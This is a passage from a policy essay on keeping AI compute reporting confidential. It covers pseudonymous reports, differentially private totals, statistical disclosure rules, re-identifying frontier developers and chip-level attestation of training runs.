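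Another objection, a political one, is that pseudonyms may make reporting acceptable to people who would have rejected it under real names, and a later legislature could then loosen the conditions for opening the names already in escrow. Key escrow would have taken away secrecy that people already had, whereas a pseudonymous report reveals less than a named one. But many compute customers aren't subject to any reports today, so even pseudonymous reporting would reduce their secrecy.

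Jurisdiction may be the hardest problem. Abelson and colleagues concede that escrow works "tolerably well" inside companies, or in a reasonably well-regulated industry within one jurisdiction. Large-scale compute roughly fits that description when the provider and the customer are in the same country. If a French company trains a model in an American data center, France may object to American officials alone deciding when to reveal the company's identity. The two governments could each appoint two of the five holders and agree on the fifth, so that neither government's appointees could reveal an identity on their own.

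The United States and China are unlikely to agree on a fifth holder. Pseudonyms would do little to help enforce American export controls anyway, because those depend on knowing who the customer is.

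## Publishing totals and noisy statistics instead of customer records

A pseudonymous report still describes a single customer, but some compute policy questions are about a whole country or industry. A government can answer those from totals without seeing any customer's record.

Heim and colleagues want governments to gather aggregated, anonymized figures on compute use for policy planning, partly to study the "compute divide" between organizations that can afford large-scale computing and those that can't. Providers could add up their customers' operations by sector, region and customer size, and send the government only the totals. The government could then see how fast national compute use is growing, what share goes to universities or hospitals, where the grid will need more power, and whether smaller users are losing access.

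Totals can't show whether a particular firm broke a rule. Even one customer's total doesn't reveal whether the customer did one large run or several small ones, and a national total reveals even less. A sudden jump in the national total might suggest that someone has started a very large run, but the regulator would have to ask the providers who.

### Official statistics on data centers

The European Union already collects statistics of this kind for energy planning. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use, water use, server capacity and data traffic every year. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at most, so the threshold equals roughly 400 H100s. The Commission sees every facility's figures, and national governments see those for their own territory, but both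 must keep them confidential. The public gets totals and averages for each country and for the Union. The averages are broken down by type or size of data center only where a category contains at least three data centers.

These figures help with energy planning. For example, eu-LISA's *Energy-Efficient Data Centres*, a factsheet from the EU agency that runs border and police databases, gives an average power usage effectiveness of 1.36, which means that cooling and other overheads use 0.36 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour the computers use. But the figures contain little information about AI. The form has no separate entry for AI chips, and its largest size category starts at 10 megawatts, so a site with 20,000 H100s, drawing about 25 megawatts, is grouped with much smaller ones.

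Coverage is also poor. The journalists Schmidt and Joyner (2026) report in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* that about 770 data centers, 36 percent of those eligible, had submitted data, and that the Commission considered only 80 percent of the data reliable. With so many data centers missing, the total may rise only because more operators have started reporting.

Schmidt and Joyner also found that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had proposed the confidentiality clause, which the Commission adopted almost word for word. Ten legal scholars told them that it may violate EU transparency rules, including the public's right to environmental information. According to their sources, the Commission feared that operators would stop reporting if it published each site's data. The low response rate suggests that confidentiality hasn't been enough to get operators to report. The Commission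 has since proposed a public sustainability label for each data center, with the first expected in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The law firm Philip Lee notes that the draft rules keep everything except the label confidential.

A compute regulator could avoid part of this dispute by deciding whom the totals are meant to protect. Customers have a good claim to keep their training schedules secret, and it is stronger than a provider's claim to keep its water use secret.

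The United States is planning a similar survey. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) describes a form that the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, would send to about 1,400 data centers with a capacity of at least 1 megawatt. One megawatt can power about 780 H100s, close to the threshold in the November chip rule. The survey would start in 2027, and the agency would publish only aggregate results under a 2018 law on confidential statistics. The law restricts such data to statistical purposes, so an AI regulator couldn't use a company's answers to investigate it, which probably encourages honest answers.

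Even energy planners want individual records for the largest users. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a separate US federal requirement for utilities to list customers using 50 megawatts or more in a register of large loads.

### Differential privacy

An exact total can reveal an individual figure. If a total falls from 13 to 7 when one firm leaves the country, that firm probably accounted for 6. Differential privacy, which computer scientists introduced in 2006, prevents this by adding calibrated random noise, so no single contributor changes the published result much.

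Let D be a set of customer records, and let D′ be the same set with one customer added or removed. A randomized procedure M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means more privacy. If ε = 1, no result can be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely with a customer's data as without it. Someone who starts with even odds on whether a firm is in the data can therefore become at most 73 percent sure. With ε = 0.1 the limit is 52 percent, and with ε = 5 it is over 99 percent.

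The same guarantee makes these statistics useless for enforcement. If a published figure could convince a regulator that a particular firm had done an undeclared run, it would violate the definition.

The usual way to protect a total is the Laplace mechanism. The agency first caps how much any customer can add to the total at Δ, and counts any larger contribution as Δ. It then adds to the total a random number x drawn from the Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(−|x|/b), with b = Δ/ε. This distribution peaks sharply at zero, falls off equally on both sides, and has a standard deviation of b√2. Adding or removing a customer changes the capped total by at most Δ, so the probability density of any published value changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which equals e^ε, as the definition requires.

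### Five firms and five thousand customers

Suppose five firms train large models using 6, 3, 2, 1 and 1 units of compute, a total of 13, where one unit is 10^25 operations. With a cap of 6 and ε = 1, the noise has a scale b of 6 and a standard deviation of about 8.5. The published total will be off by more than 4 units half the time and negative about 6 percent of the time, so nobody could use it to follow a trend.

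If the agency matched the noise to the average contribution, 2.6 units, instead of the largest, 6 units, the firm with 1 unit would have more protection than promised. But the largest firm, whose figures competitors most want to know, would have an effective ε of 2.3, and removing it could make some results about ten times (e^(6/2.6)) more or less likely.

Lowering the cap reduces the noise, but it also removes most of the information about the largest firms.

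| Cap (units) | Total after applying the cap | Standard deviation of the noise, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.4 |

With a cap of 1, the statistic is only an inaccurate count of the firms. The agency should set the cap in advance from public information, such as the capacity of the largest known data centers. If it instead set the cap at the largest firm's actual usage, publishing a cap of 6 would reveal that usage exactly. A cap based on public information would probably be higher and require more noise.

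The method works far better for small users. Suppose that 5,000 customers use an average of 0.002 units each, for a total of 10 units, and the cap is 0.01 units, or 10^23 operations, about what eight H100s can do in a year. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.014 units, or 0.14 percent of the total. The agency could publish the total to two significant digits, and the noise would rarely change it.

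The largest firms and the small users shouldn't go into the same total, because a cap high enough for the largest firm would add noise of 8.5 units to the small users' 10 units. The agency could publish noisy statistics on customers below the cap and leave the largest few to individual reports, named or pseudonymous. Publishing anything about those few firms without identifying them is a separate problem.

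### Publishing more than once

Each publication uses some of the privacy budget. If an agency publishes the same total twelve times with fresh noise, a reader can average the results to reduce the noise from 8.5 units to about 2.4. In general, the values of ε add up, so twelve releases with ε = 1 have a combined ε of 12. One customer's presence can then make a set of results up to about 160,000 times more likely.

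An agency that wants monthly figures on small users and a yearly ε of 1 could give each month one-twelfth of the budget. If a customer could contribute up to 0.01 units every month, the noise in each monthly total would have a standard deviation of about 0.17 units, a fifth of a typical month's total of 0.83. Applying the 0.01 cap to the customer's whole year would be better, because one customer could then change the twelve totals by only 0.01 units combined, and noise with the original standard deviation of 0.014 units would be enough for each month.

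Breaking the total down by sector uses no extra privacy budget if each customer belongs to only one sector, but a second breakdown of the same customers by region does. If the energy agency and the AI regulator publish separate statistics on the same customers, their budgets add up too, so someone has to track the combined total. The budget also has to cover future years. A customer who appears in the statistics for ten years at ε = 1 a year has a combined ε of 10, so anyone promising "ε = 1" should state that it covers only one year.

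The cap must also apply to a customer's total across providers. If three providers each apply a cap of 0.01, someone who uses all three can contribute 0.03 and gets a third of the promised protection. Providers could apply a joint cap using the yearly codes from pseudonymous reports, but they would have to extend those codes to thousands of small customers, which would undo some of the benefit.

### Adding up figures that nobody sees

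Differential privacy protects customers from readers of the statistics, but the agency that adds the noise still sees the real figures, as the European Commission does with its energy data. Secure aggregation prevents this by computing a total without any party seeing the others' inputs.

One method uses random masks that cancel out. Suppose that providers A, B and C have totals of 6, 4 and 3 units, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 100. Each pair privately agrees on a random number from 0 to 99, which one provider adds to its total and the other subtracts from its own. A and B choose 47, A and C choose 85, and B and C choose 30.

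| Provider | True total | Masks | Number sent to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | + 47 + 85 | 38 |
| B | 4 | − 47 + 30 | 87 |
| C | 3 | − 85 − 30 | 88 |

The agency adds 38, 87 and 88 to get 213, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 100. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel out. Any single number the agency receives is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99, whatever the provider's true total.

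If C fails to send its number, the other two numbers still contain the masks they share with C, and the sum is meaningless. Providers can prepare by dividing their masks among themselves with Shamir's method, so the rest can reconstruct the missing ones. If A and B pool their figures, they can subtract them from the published total and learn C's figure, because secure aggregation doesn't protect against deductions from the result. To prevent this, each provider can add a portion of the Laplace noise before masking, with enough extra to protect C even if A and B subtract their portions. The agency then sees only a noisy total.

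The main weakness is that nobody can check the figures providers enter. Provider A could enter 0 instead of 6, and the agency would have no individual figure to question. Cryptographic checks can show that a figure falls within a permitted range, but not that it is true. In the European case, officials could at least see the facility reports behind a suspicious total. A sensible compromise would be to have each provider keep its figures and a hash of them, and let an auditor compare a random sample with the provider's bills.

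For a few dozen providers, secure aggregation is probably worth the trouble only if they refuse to trust a statistics office. It would be more useful between countries, because two governments could learn their combined compute use without either disclosing its own total to a third party, although each could still work out the other's total by subtracting its own.

### The 2020 US census

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy to protect the results of the 2020 census. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), the bureau reasoned that faster computers, voter registration lists and commercial data had made it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous statistics. Its staff had reconstructed individual records from the published 2010 tables and matched some of them to names. Some demographers replied that many of the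 matches could have occurred by chance.

The bureau published each state's total population exactly and added noise to the figures for smaller areas. It set a total ε of 19.61 for the data that states use to draw voting districts, under a slightly looser version of the definition. Taken at face value, that permits a likelihood ratio of about 330 million, which is hardly a guarantee. The bureau's defenders answer that this worst case combines many tables, each of which used only a small part of the budget. The value was a compromise with data users, who had feared after early tests that the statistics would be unusable. States did use the noisy data to draw their districts.

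Critics also object that the errors are systematic. Columbia Gorge News reports that the noise tends to raise rural counts and lower urban ones. One likely reason is that the bureau didn't publish negative populations. Correcting negative counts raises the smallest counts on average, and since the state total is fixed, other counts must fall. A compute agency that replaced negative totals with zero would overstate the totals for the smallest sectors in the same way. To avoid this, it could publish the negative numbers with an explanation, or combine small sectors before adding noise.

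The political dispute over differential privacy has lasted longer than the technical one. Alabama sued over the method in 2021, and a court dismissed the case. In September 2025, America First Legal, a group co-founded by Trump adviser Stephen Miller, joined a suit to ban it from the 2030 census and have the 2020 results reissued without it, according to Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census*. Judges ruled that the challenge came too late, but 404 Media reports that the group filed again in February 2026. Benjamin Osborne of the Center for Renewing America, a conservative policy group, wrote that the government had replaced real communities with "statistical fiction". The Census Bureau announced the method in 2018, during Trump's first term, according to Columbia Gorge News.

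If the bureau stopped adding noise, it would still have a legal duty to protect people's answers, so it might have to publish less data instead, as the title of Michigan Public's report suggests. An agency publishing national compute statistics would also have to choose between adding noise and publishing less, but the stakes would be lower because nobody's voting district depends on those statistics. The stakes would rise if a government used them to divide subsidies among regions or universities, because a recipient that lost money to random noise would have good reason to sue.

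## Identifying firms when only a few train at the largest scale

A pseudonym hides a company only if several companies could be behind it. Very few companies train models at the largest scale, and outsiders already publish estimates of how many chips the biggest ones use, so a regulator could often guess whose report it was reading without asking anyone to unseal the name.

### How many developers there are

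By June 2025, developers had announced more than 30 models that took over 10^25 operations to train, according to *Data on AI Models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. A detailed list from Epoch AI names 33 from 12 developers, ranging from OpenAI with eight to the Saudi oil company Aramco with one. Only two had estimates above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

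The numbers have probably grown since then. The median forecast by Kumar and Manning implies about 77 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. At the 2025 ratio of models to developers, these would come from 28 developers. But the leading labs now release several models a year, so the number of developers is probably between 12 and 28.

For 10^26, it helps to look at who has enough chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

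| Developer | Chips in use (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Even SpaceXAI could have performed 10^26 operations in about five days by running all its chips at 40 percent utilization. A few other companies, including some in China, can probably reach that total in a reasonable time. A report of a training run above 10^26 operations could therefore be about any of perhaps five to ten companies.

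This group of possible subjects is the report's anonymity set. Its size depends on what triggers the report. Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs together probably still use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a report triggered by total usage or chip capacity could be about many more companies than one triggered by a single training run. Lowering the threshold for training runs would also enlarge the set, since more companies would have to report, but each would be harder to identify. Raising the threshold over time, one option Epoch AI suggests, would keep the set small.

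Counting the firms a report could be about can overstate how well their identities are protected. Suppose there are ten candidates, but the evidence makes one 91 percent likely and each of the others 1 percent likely. A common measure of the effective number of candidates is 2^H, where H is the entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the candidates' probabilities. This number is about 1.6 here, compared with 10 if all ten firms were equally likely.

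### Matching a coded report to a company

Outsiders can find clues to most of the details in a pseudonymous report, such as the number and type of chips and the dates of the run.

The number of chips in a data center is related to the building's size, which is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers count cooling units and fans in satellite images, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and convert that into electrical power and then into chips. They also read local air-quality permits, which list backup generators, and follow construction through repeated images. At a Google site in Omaha, they estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven cooling towers, almost exactly what a permit implied. They expect their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies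 a data center model that relies partly on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

The type of chip narrows the search further. A report that mentions Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips points to that company as the provider, and few developers rent tens of thousands of chips from either. Securities filings can reveal large chip purchases and computing contracts. When a developer releases a model, outsiders also learn roughly when its training ended.

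Some training schedules are public in advance. In the LessWrong discussion that backslashN began, Vladimir Nesov cites Anthropic's decision to delay a large training run until January 2027 and guesses that the run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. If the regulator received a report that month of a run near that size, using a code in place of the developer's name would do little to hide its identity.

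Here is an invented case with ten possible subjects. The report describes a run on 60,000 Nvidia chips that should finish in May.

| Firm | Chips | Estimated size of its largest site | Next major release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nvidia | 100,000 | July |
| B | Nvidia | 80,000 | December |
| C | Nvidia | 70,000 | February |
| D | Google | 90,000 | August |
| E | Nvidia | 30,000 | July |
| F | Nvidia | 15,000 | September |
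| G | Nvidia | 12,000 | June |
| H | Amazon | 60,000 | July |
| I | Nvidia | 10,000 | August |
| J | Google | 40,000 | October |

Seven firms use Nvidia chips, but only Firms A, B and C have a site that could hold 60,000 of them, even if the estimates of site capacity are too low by a factor of 1.4. If developers usually release a model within four months of training it, the report is about Firm A.

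This inference could be wrong, because Firm E may have a site that nobody has found, or Firm B may have held its model back for safety testing. But it is good enough for a competitor who has stolen the reports or for a curious official. The release date also becomes known only later, so a reader with three candidates in May has only one by December. A code that protects a company during a run may therefore stop protecting it afterwards, while the report is still on file.

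A less detailed report makes the firm harder to identify. Suppose the provider reports only that the run uses at least 25,000 chips of any make and will finish between April and June. By the same reasoning, the customer could be A, D, E, H or J. The regulator still gets its early warning, but has less information for adding up the computation in a run split among several providers. It could ask for the number of operations to the nearest 10^25 and leave out the chip model, which matters mainly for checking the provider's arithmetic.

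### Deducing one firm's figure from a total

Publishing only totals doesn't hide each firm's compute use when there are few contributors. Suppose three firms use 6, 3 and 0.5 units of compute, where one unit is again 10^25 operations, and the government publishes the total of 9.5. The second firm can subtract its own 3 units and learn that the other two used 6.5 between them, so the largest firm used at most 6.5, only 0.5 more than the true figure. If the second firm knows that the third is tiny, it has a very good estimate of the largest firm's use. The largest firm can subtract its own 6 units and learn that the second used at most 3.5.

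Somebody who knows two of the figures can make a more accurate estimate. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a guide for European statistical agencies, gives the example of a financial adviser who works for several of the companies whose figures make up a total. Similarly, a compute provider that serves the second and third firms could subtract their combined 3.5 from the total and find that the first firm's figure is exactly 6.

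Figures that companies publish themselves can also reveal another firm's compute use. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs report how they allocate their compute. If two of three firms published their totals, anyone could subtract them from an official total for all three to get the third firm's figure.

Even a count of firms can reveal that an unknown one exists. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, written by Linehan and Dineen for Ireland's statistics office, gives the example of two uranium mining companies that don't know about each other. If a table shows two uranium companies, each learns that it has a rival. Similarly, if everyone knows of three developers with runs above 10^26 and the government reports four, people will start looking for the fourth.

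### The rules that statistical agencies use

Statistical agencies have dealt with this problem for decades when publishing figures on industries with few companies. They use three main kinds of rule to decide when to withhold a total.

A minimum-contributor rule withholds any total with fewer than n contributors. Hundepool and colleagues say that n is normally 3, because if there are only two contributors, each can calculate the other's figure exactly. Linehan and Dineen say that business statisticians often cite a minimum of 5. The rule does not account for how unequal the contributors are.

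Under a dominance rule, an agency withholds a total if the n largest contributors account for more than k percent of it. Some agencies consider only the largest contributor, which Hundepool and colleagues consider inadequate. In their example, two companies contribute 50,000 and 49,000 to a total of 100,000. Neither dominates, yet the smaller company can estimate the larger's figure to within 2 percent.

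The p-percent rule addresses this directly. If X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the agency withholds X when:

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The left side is the error the second-largest contributor would make if it subtracted its own figure from the total and attributed the rest to the largest contributor. For the three firms, this error is 9.5 − 6 − 3 = 0.5, or 8.3 percent of the largest firm's figure of 6.

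| Rule | Calculation for 6, 3 and 0.5 units | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 contributors | 3 contributors | Publish |
| At least 5 contributors | 3 contributors | Withhold |
| Largest has at most 90 percent | 63 percent | Publish |
| Two largest have at most 80 percent | 95 percent | Withhold |
| p = 5 | 0.5 is more than 0.3 | Publish |
| p = 10 | 0.5 is less than 0.6 | Withhold |
| p = 25 | 0.5 is less than 1.5 | Withhold |

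Hundepool and colleagues recommend the p-percent rule. Choosing p means judging how close an estimate has to be before it does harm. For training runs, p = 25 seems more suitable than p = 5, because a competitor would want to know a rival's compute even to within 10 percent.

A few more contributors make a large difference. The five firms in the earlier example used 6, 3, 2, 1 and 1 units. The three smallest used 4 units together, or 67 percent of what the largest used, so the exact total would pass the rule with p = 25. It would still lack the guarantee of differential privacy, because the rule covers only what one contributor can learn from one total.

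Agencies should keep p secret because a firm that knows it can estimate a competitor's figure more closely. In the three-firm example, suppose the second firm knows that the government used p = 5 and still published the total. It can then infer that the remainder is at least 5 percent of the largest firm's figure. This lowers its upper limit for that figure from 6.5 to 6.5/1.05, or about 6.2, when the true figure is 6. An AI regulator may find this secrecy awkward if it has to explain its methods in public.

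Withholding one total is often not enough. If the government hides the 9.5 units but publishes a national total of 19.5 and a total of 10 for all smaller customers, anyone can find the hidden figure by subtraction. The government has to hide a second figure, or publish only the national total, which passes the p-percent test easily but doesn't show how compute is divided between large and small users. It could also ask the firms for permission to publish. If every producer at risk agrees, American farm statisticians can publish some figures that would otherwise be too revealing.

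### Whether masking is worth the trouble

One view is that masking is pointless for companies that everyone can name. Five of the likely subjects already appear in Epoch AI's estimates, and OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity reached 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Codes and escrow cost money and may make officials careless with reports they wrongly believe to be anonymous. It would be simpler to accept named reports and protect them with a legal duty of confidentiality, penalties for leaks, and a ban on using them for anything except AI oversight. The ban would matter if, for example, another part of the government were negotiating to buy a developer's models.

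The opposing view is that a company's name and rough size reveal little about what it is training. Epoch AI puts Google DeepMind's compute at about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development, so even an exact fleet size wouldn't give the size of any one run. Estimates of individual runs can be worse. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring training compute from benchmark scores, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. After Anthropic disclosed information about its 2026 models, Nesov cut an earlier guess about some of them from 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to 25,000.

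Developers evidently value this secrecy. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the company's figures had a competitive downside, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Disclosing failed runs is probably even more sensitive, because investors and rivals may otherwise never hear of them.

The reports would therefore contain real secrets, but a code stops protecting the size and dates in a report once an official can tell that it is about Firm A. For the largest developers, most of the protection has to come from leaving out detail and restricting who can read the reports. Codes protect failed runs somewhat better because no release follows to help identify the firm. If Firm A had abandoned its run in the invented case, the reader would still have had three candidates.

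Codes protect a company's identity much more when outsiders aren't already watching the company. Epoch AI estimates that its data center database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. The database can miss sites below 100 megawatts, and Epoch often can't establish who rents a site it has found. A start-up training on 20,000 rented H100s, which draw about 25 megawatts, could easily escape notice. A report that named the start-up would reveal it to every official who read the report and to anyone who stole the file.

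A regulator should probably give every company a code, but write its confidentiality rules on the assumption that readers will identify the largest companies anyway. Naming the famous companies and using codes only for the rest would save little and leave newcomers more exposed. Readers can't match all of the large developers' medium-sized and failed runs to a company, so reporting those runs under codes too makes a newcomer's report harder to pick out.

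## Having the chips attest to what they ran

Recent AI chips can sign statements about the hardware and software in use. A regulator could check the signature and learn that an approved program had counted fewer than 10^26 operations, without seeing the readings behind the count. This would be most useful for firms that train models in their own data centers, because no independent provider has billing records of their computing use.

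### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the people who administer it. The processor encrypts whatever leaves this protected area. Cloud companies sell the feature as confidential computing.

Before customers send any secrets to such a machine, they need evidence that the protection is real. Remote attestation provides this evidence as a signed statement from the chip about which hardware and software it is running. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describe the process for NVIDIA's chips. In outline, it works as follows:

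1. During manufacture, NVIDIA fixes a private signing key in each chip, where no software can read it.
2. When the chip starts, it loads only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature. The hardware then blocks changes to the firmware until the next restart.
3. The machine computes hashes of its software, a step called measurement. The AI chip's measurements cover its own firmware and settings. The main processor, which must be a suitable Intel or AMD model, measures the protected virtual machine where the customer's code will run.
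4. A verifier sends a fresh random number, and the hardware signs it together with the measurements. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one.
5. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
6. If everything matches, the customer releases the keys that decrypt its model and data.

### What a signed report proves

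A valid report shows that a genuine chip started up in a particular mode with software that matches a particular hash. Unless someone has examined the code behind that hash, the regulator learns only that some program ran and whether it was the same one as last time.

Examining a developer's whole training program would be impractical because engineers change it constantly, every change produces a new hash, and the reviewer would see the trade secrets the scheme is supposed to protect. It would be easier to approve a small counting program that runs beside the training code and rarely changes.

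Attestation can show that the code was approved without showing what the customer did with it. NVIDIA says attestation is typically a one-time check at startup, so if the approved virtual machine lets its user log in and run any script, the report will look the same whatever the user does next. The code's hash also gives no information about the training data unless the program records it. NVIDIA cautions customers that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself".

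Confidential computing can make oversight harder. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that full confidential mode turns off the chips' performance counters because they could reveal what a customer is doing. It also lets technicians see only basic health data through the server's management channel. A provider would probably lose many of the node-level readings that workload classifiers use, though it would still have billing and power data. A regulator could require customers close to the reporting threshold to run the approved counting program whenever they use confidential mode.

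Attestation already suits the smaller task of vetting customers. A provider could load its billing records into a protected virtual machine that runs a published program to apply the reporting rule. The whole calculation fits on one ordinary server. The attestation would show the regulator which program had produced the verdict. The regulator would still need its random re-checks, because attestation can't show that the records the provider loaded were true.

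### Usage receipts from a guarantee processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for attesting to training itself. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with an extra processor, called a guarantee processor. This processor would sit between the chip and the outside world and could read all the data and instructions going in and out. If someone tampered with the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the signing key.

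The guarantee processors would sign detailed claims about each chip's work and combine them into a more general one. Petrie and colleagues give the example of proving that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, without revealing the exact number. In the earlier example of 20,000 H100s that perform about 6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, each guarantee processor would count about 3 × 10^21 operations and sign a receipt with the count, the dates and a code for the run. One of them would add up the receipts and sign a statement that the run took fewer than 10^26 operations, which is all the regulator would receive.

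The sum is too low if some receipts are missing. A developer that trained on 40,000 chips could submit the receipts from only half of them and appear to be under the threshold. The guarantee processors could help prevent this by recording which other chips they exchanged data with, and the regulator could compare the number of receipts with the number of chips on the bill. A firm that trains on its own chips would instead need some other way to account for all chip-hours.

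Petrie and colleagues suggest that a developer could use receipts to prove more than the size of a training run, such as a model's score on a safety test or the use of a particular training technique, without disclosing the model. They acknowledge that it is very hard to rule out that a developer trained the model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, a problem that counting operations avoids.

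A chip's signature can also help establish its location with little other data. A trusted server sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. This could help enforce export controls by revealing smuggled chips, but it doesn't show who is renting a chip that is where it should be.

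### How close these mechanisms are to use

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale of readiness. These are the ones most relevant to attestation, with billing records for comparison:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Deployable now |
| Remote attestation that builds on today's commercial chips | Near-term |
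| Checking a chip's location by timing its replies | Near-term |
| Attesting to the properties of a training workload | Requires research and development |
| Tamper-resistant counting of operations on the chip | Requires research and development |
| Claims signed by a guarantee processor | Requires research and development |
| Training runs that need several governments' signatures to start | Speculative |

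The H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and power, and adapting them would be the cheapest way to count operations on the chip. The paper ranks this option weakest against a dishonest owner, because the counters were designed for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware. It proposes adapted counters for domestic regulation, where providers cooperate, and sealed enclosures for international agreements. No one yet knows how much a guarantee processor would slow down the chip.

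Leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to build counting into the hardware, according to an estimate the paper cites, and the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. Even if the work had started in April 2026, most AI chips would not have the feature until sometime between late 2031 and 2034. A regulator that needs reports before then can't rely on new hardware for them.

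### Confidential computing across many chips

The low rating for attested workloads rests partly on an outdated claim. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* states that confidential computing on AI chips doesn't yet work across multiple chips. The claim comes from Petrie and colleagues, who were writing in April 2025. By that August, Nertney and Mandakolathur were describing protected groups of eight chips.

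| Chips | Largest protected group | Are the links between AI chips encrypted? |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | 8, in one server | No |
| B200, B300 | 8, in one server | Yes |
| Rubin | 72, in one rack | Yes |

The B200's software arrived later than its hardware. NVIDIA's 580 driver supported only one Blackwell chip in each protected virtual machine, according to its release notes. In the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed that an eight-chip B200 system worked with the 590 driver. Corvex, a small cloud provider, completed a production deployment on eight-chip B200 servers on March 3, 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Corvex Achieves Confidential Computing Milestone on NVIDIA HGX B200 Systems*. That was a month before the taxonomy appeared. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists multi-chip use for the H100, H200 and B200,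 provided that all the AI chips in a server belong to one virtual machine. This condition doesn't limit large developers, because they rent whole servers anyway.

The Rubin system extends the protection to a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 main processors. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that the system is in production. But a training run on 20,000 chips would need about 280 such racks, or 2,500 eight-chip servers. A verifier could easily check 2,500 signed reports, but would find it harder to establish that those machines, and no others, had worked together on one run.

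NVIDIA's engineers are working on the same problem at a smaller scale. In a conference talk in June, Nertney and Gilson (2026) presented the company's method for confidential computing across several machines. They said it was a challenge to attest to dozens of processors and switches as a single system. They listed unsolved problems, including gaps in the standards for what a verifier should accept and how to bind separate components so that one can't substitute for another.

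The measured slowdown from confidential mode is small, at least for running models. NVIDIA tested a large open model, Qwen 3.5, on B300 chips with confidential mode on and off, varying the number of simultaneous users from 4 to 256. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 2.0 to 7.5 percent with short prompts (about 5 percent on average) and by 1.0 to 3.6 percent with long ones (about 3 percent on average). The company advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, which is close to the best of these results.

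These figures may not carry over to training. Much of the slowdown comes from a fixed delay each time the main processor sends the chip a piece of work. Training usually involves larger pieces, so this delay would probably matter less. But a large training run also constantly moves data between servers, which this test didn't measure. If training slowed by 7.5 percent, the worst result in the test, a 90-day run would take about a week longer. An extra week on 20,000 rented chips would be expensive, and a developer would want a reason to accept it.

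Some developers already have a reason to use attestation, because they want to keep their models secret from the companies that house them. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that on October 21, 2026, NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, a service that lets developers of leading models run sensitive work on dedicated servers in other companies' data centers. The developer operates the machines and checks the attestation reports itself, and the infrastructure provider stays outside the protected area. If this becomes common, providers will know how many chips a customer rents but much less about what the chips do. The developer would hold the evidence that a regulator might want, so the law would have to require the developer to share it.

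### Keys, missing chips and hostile owners

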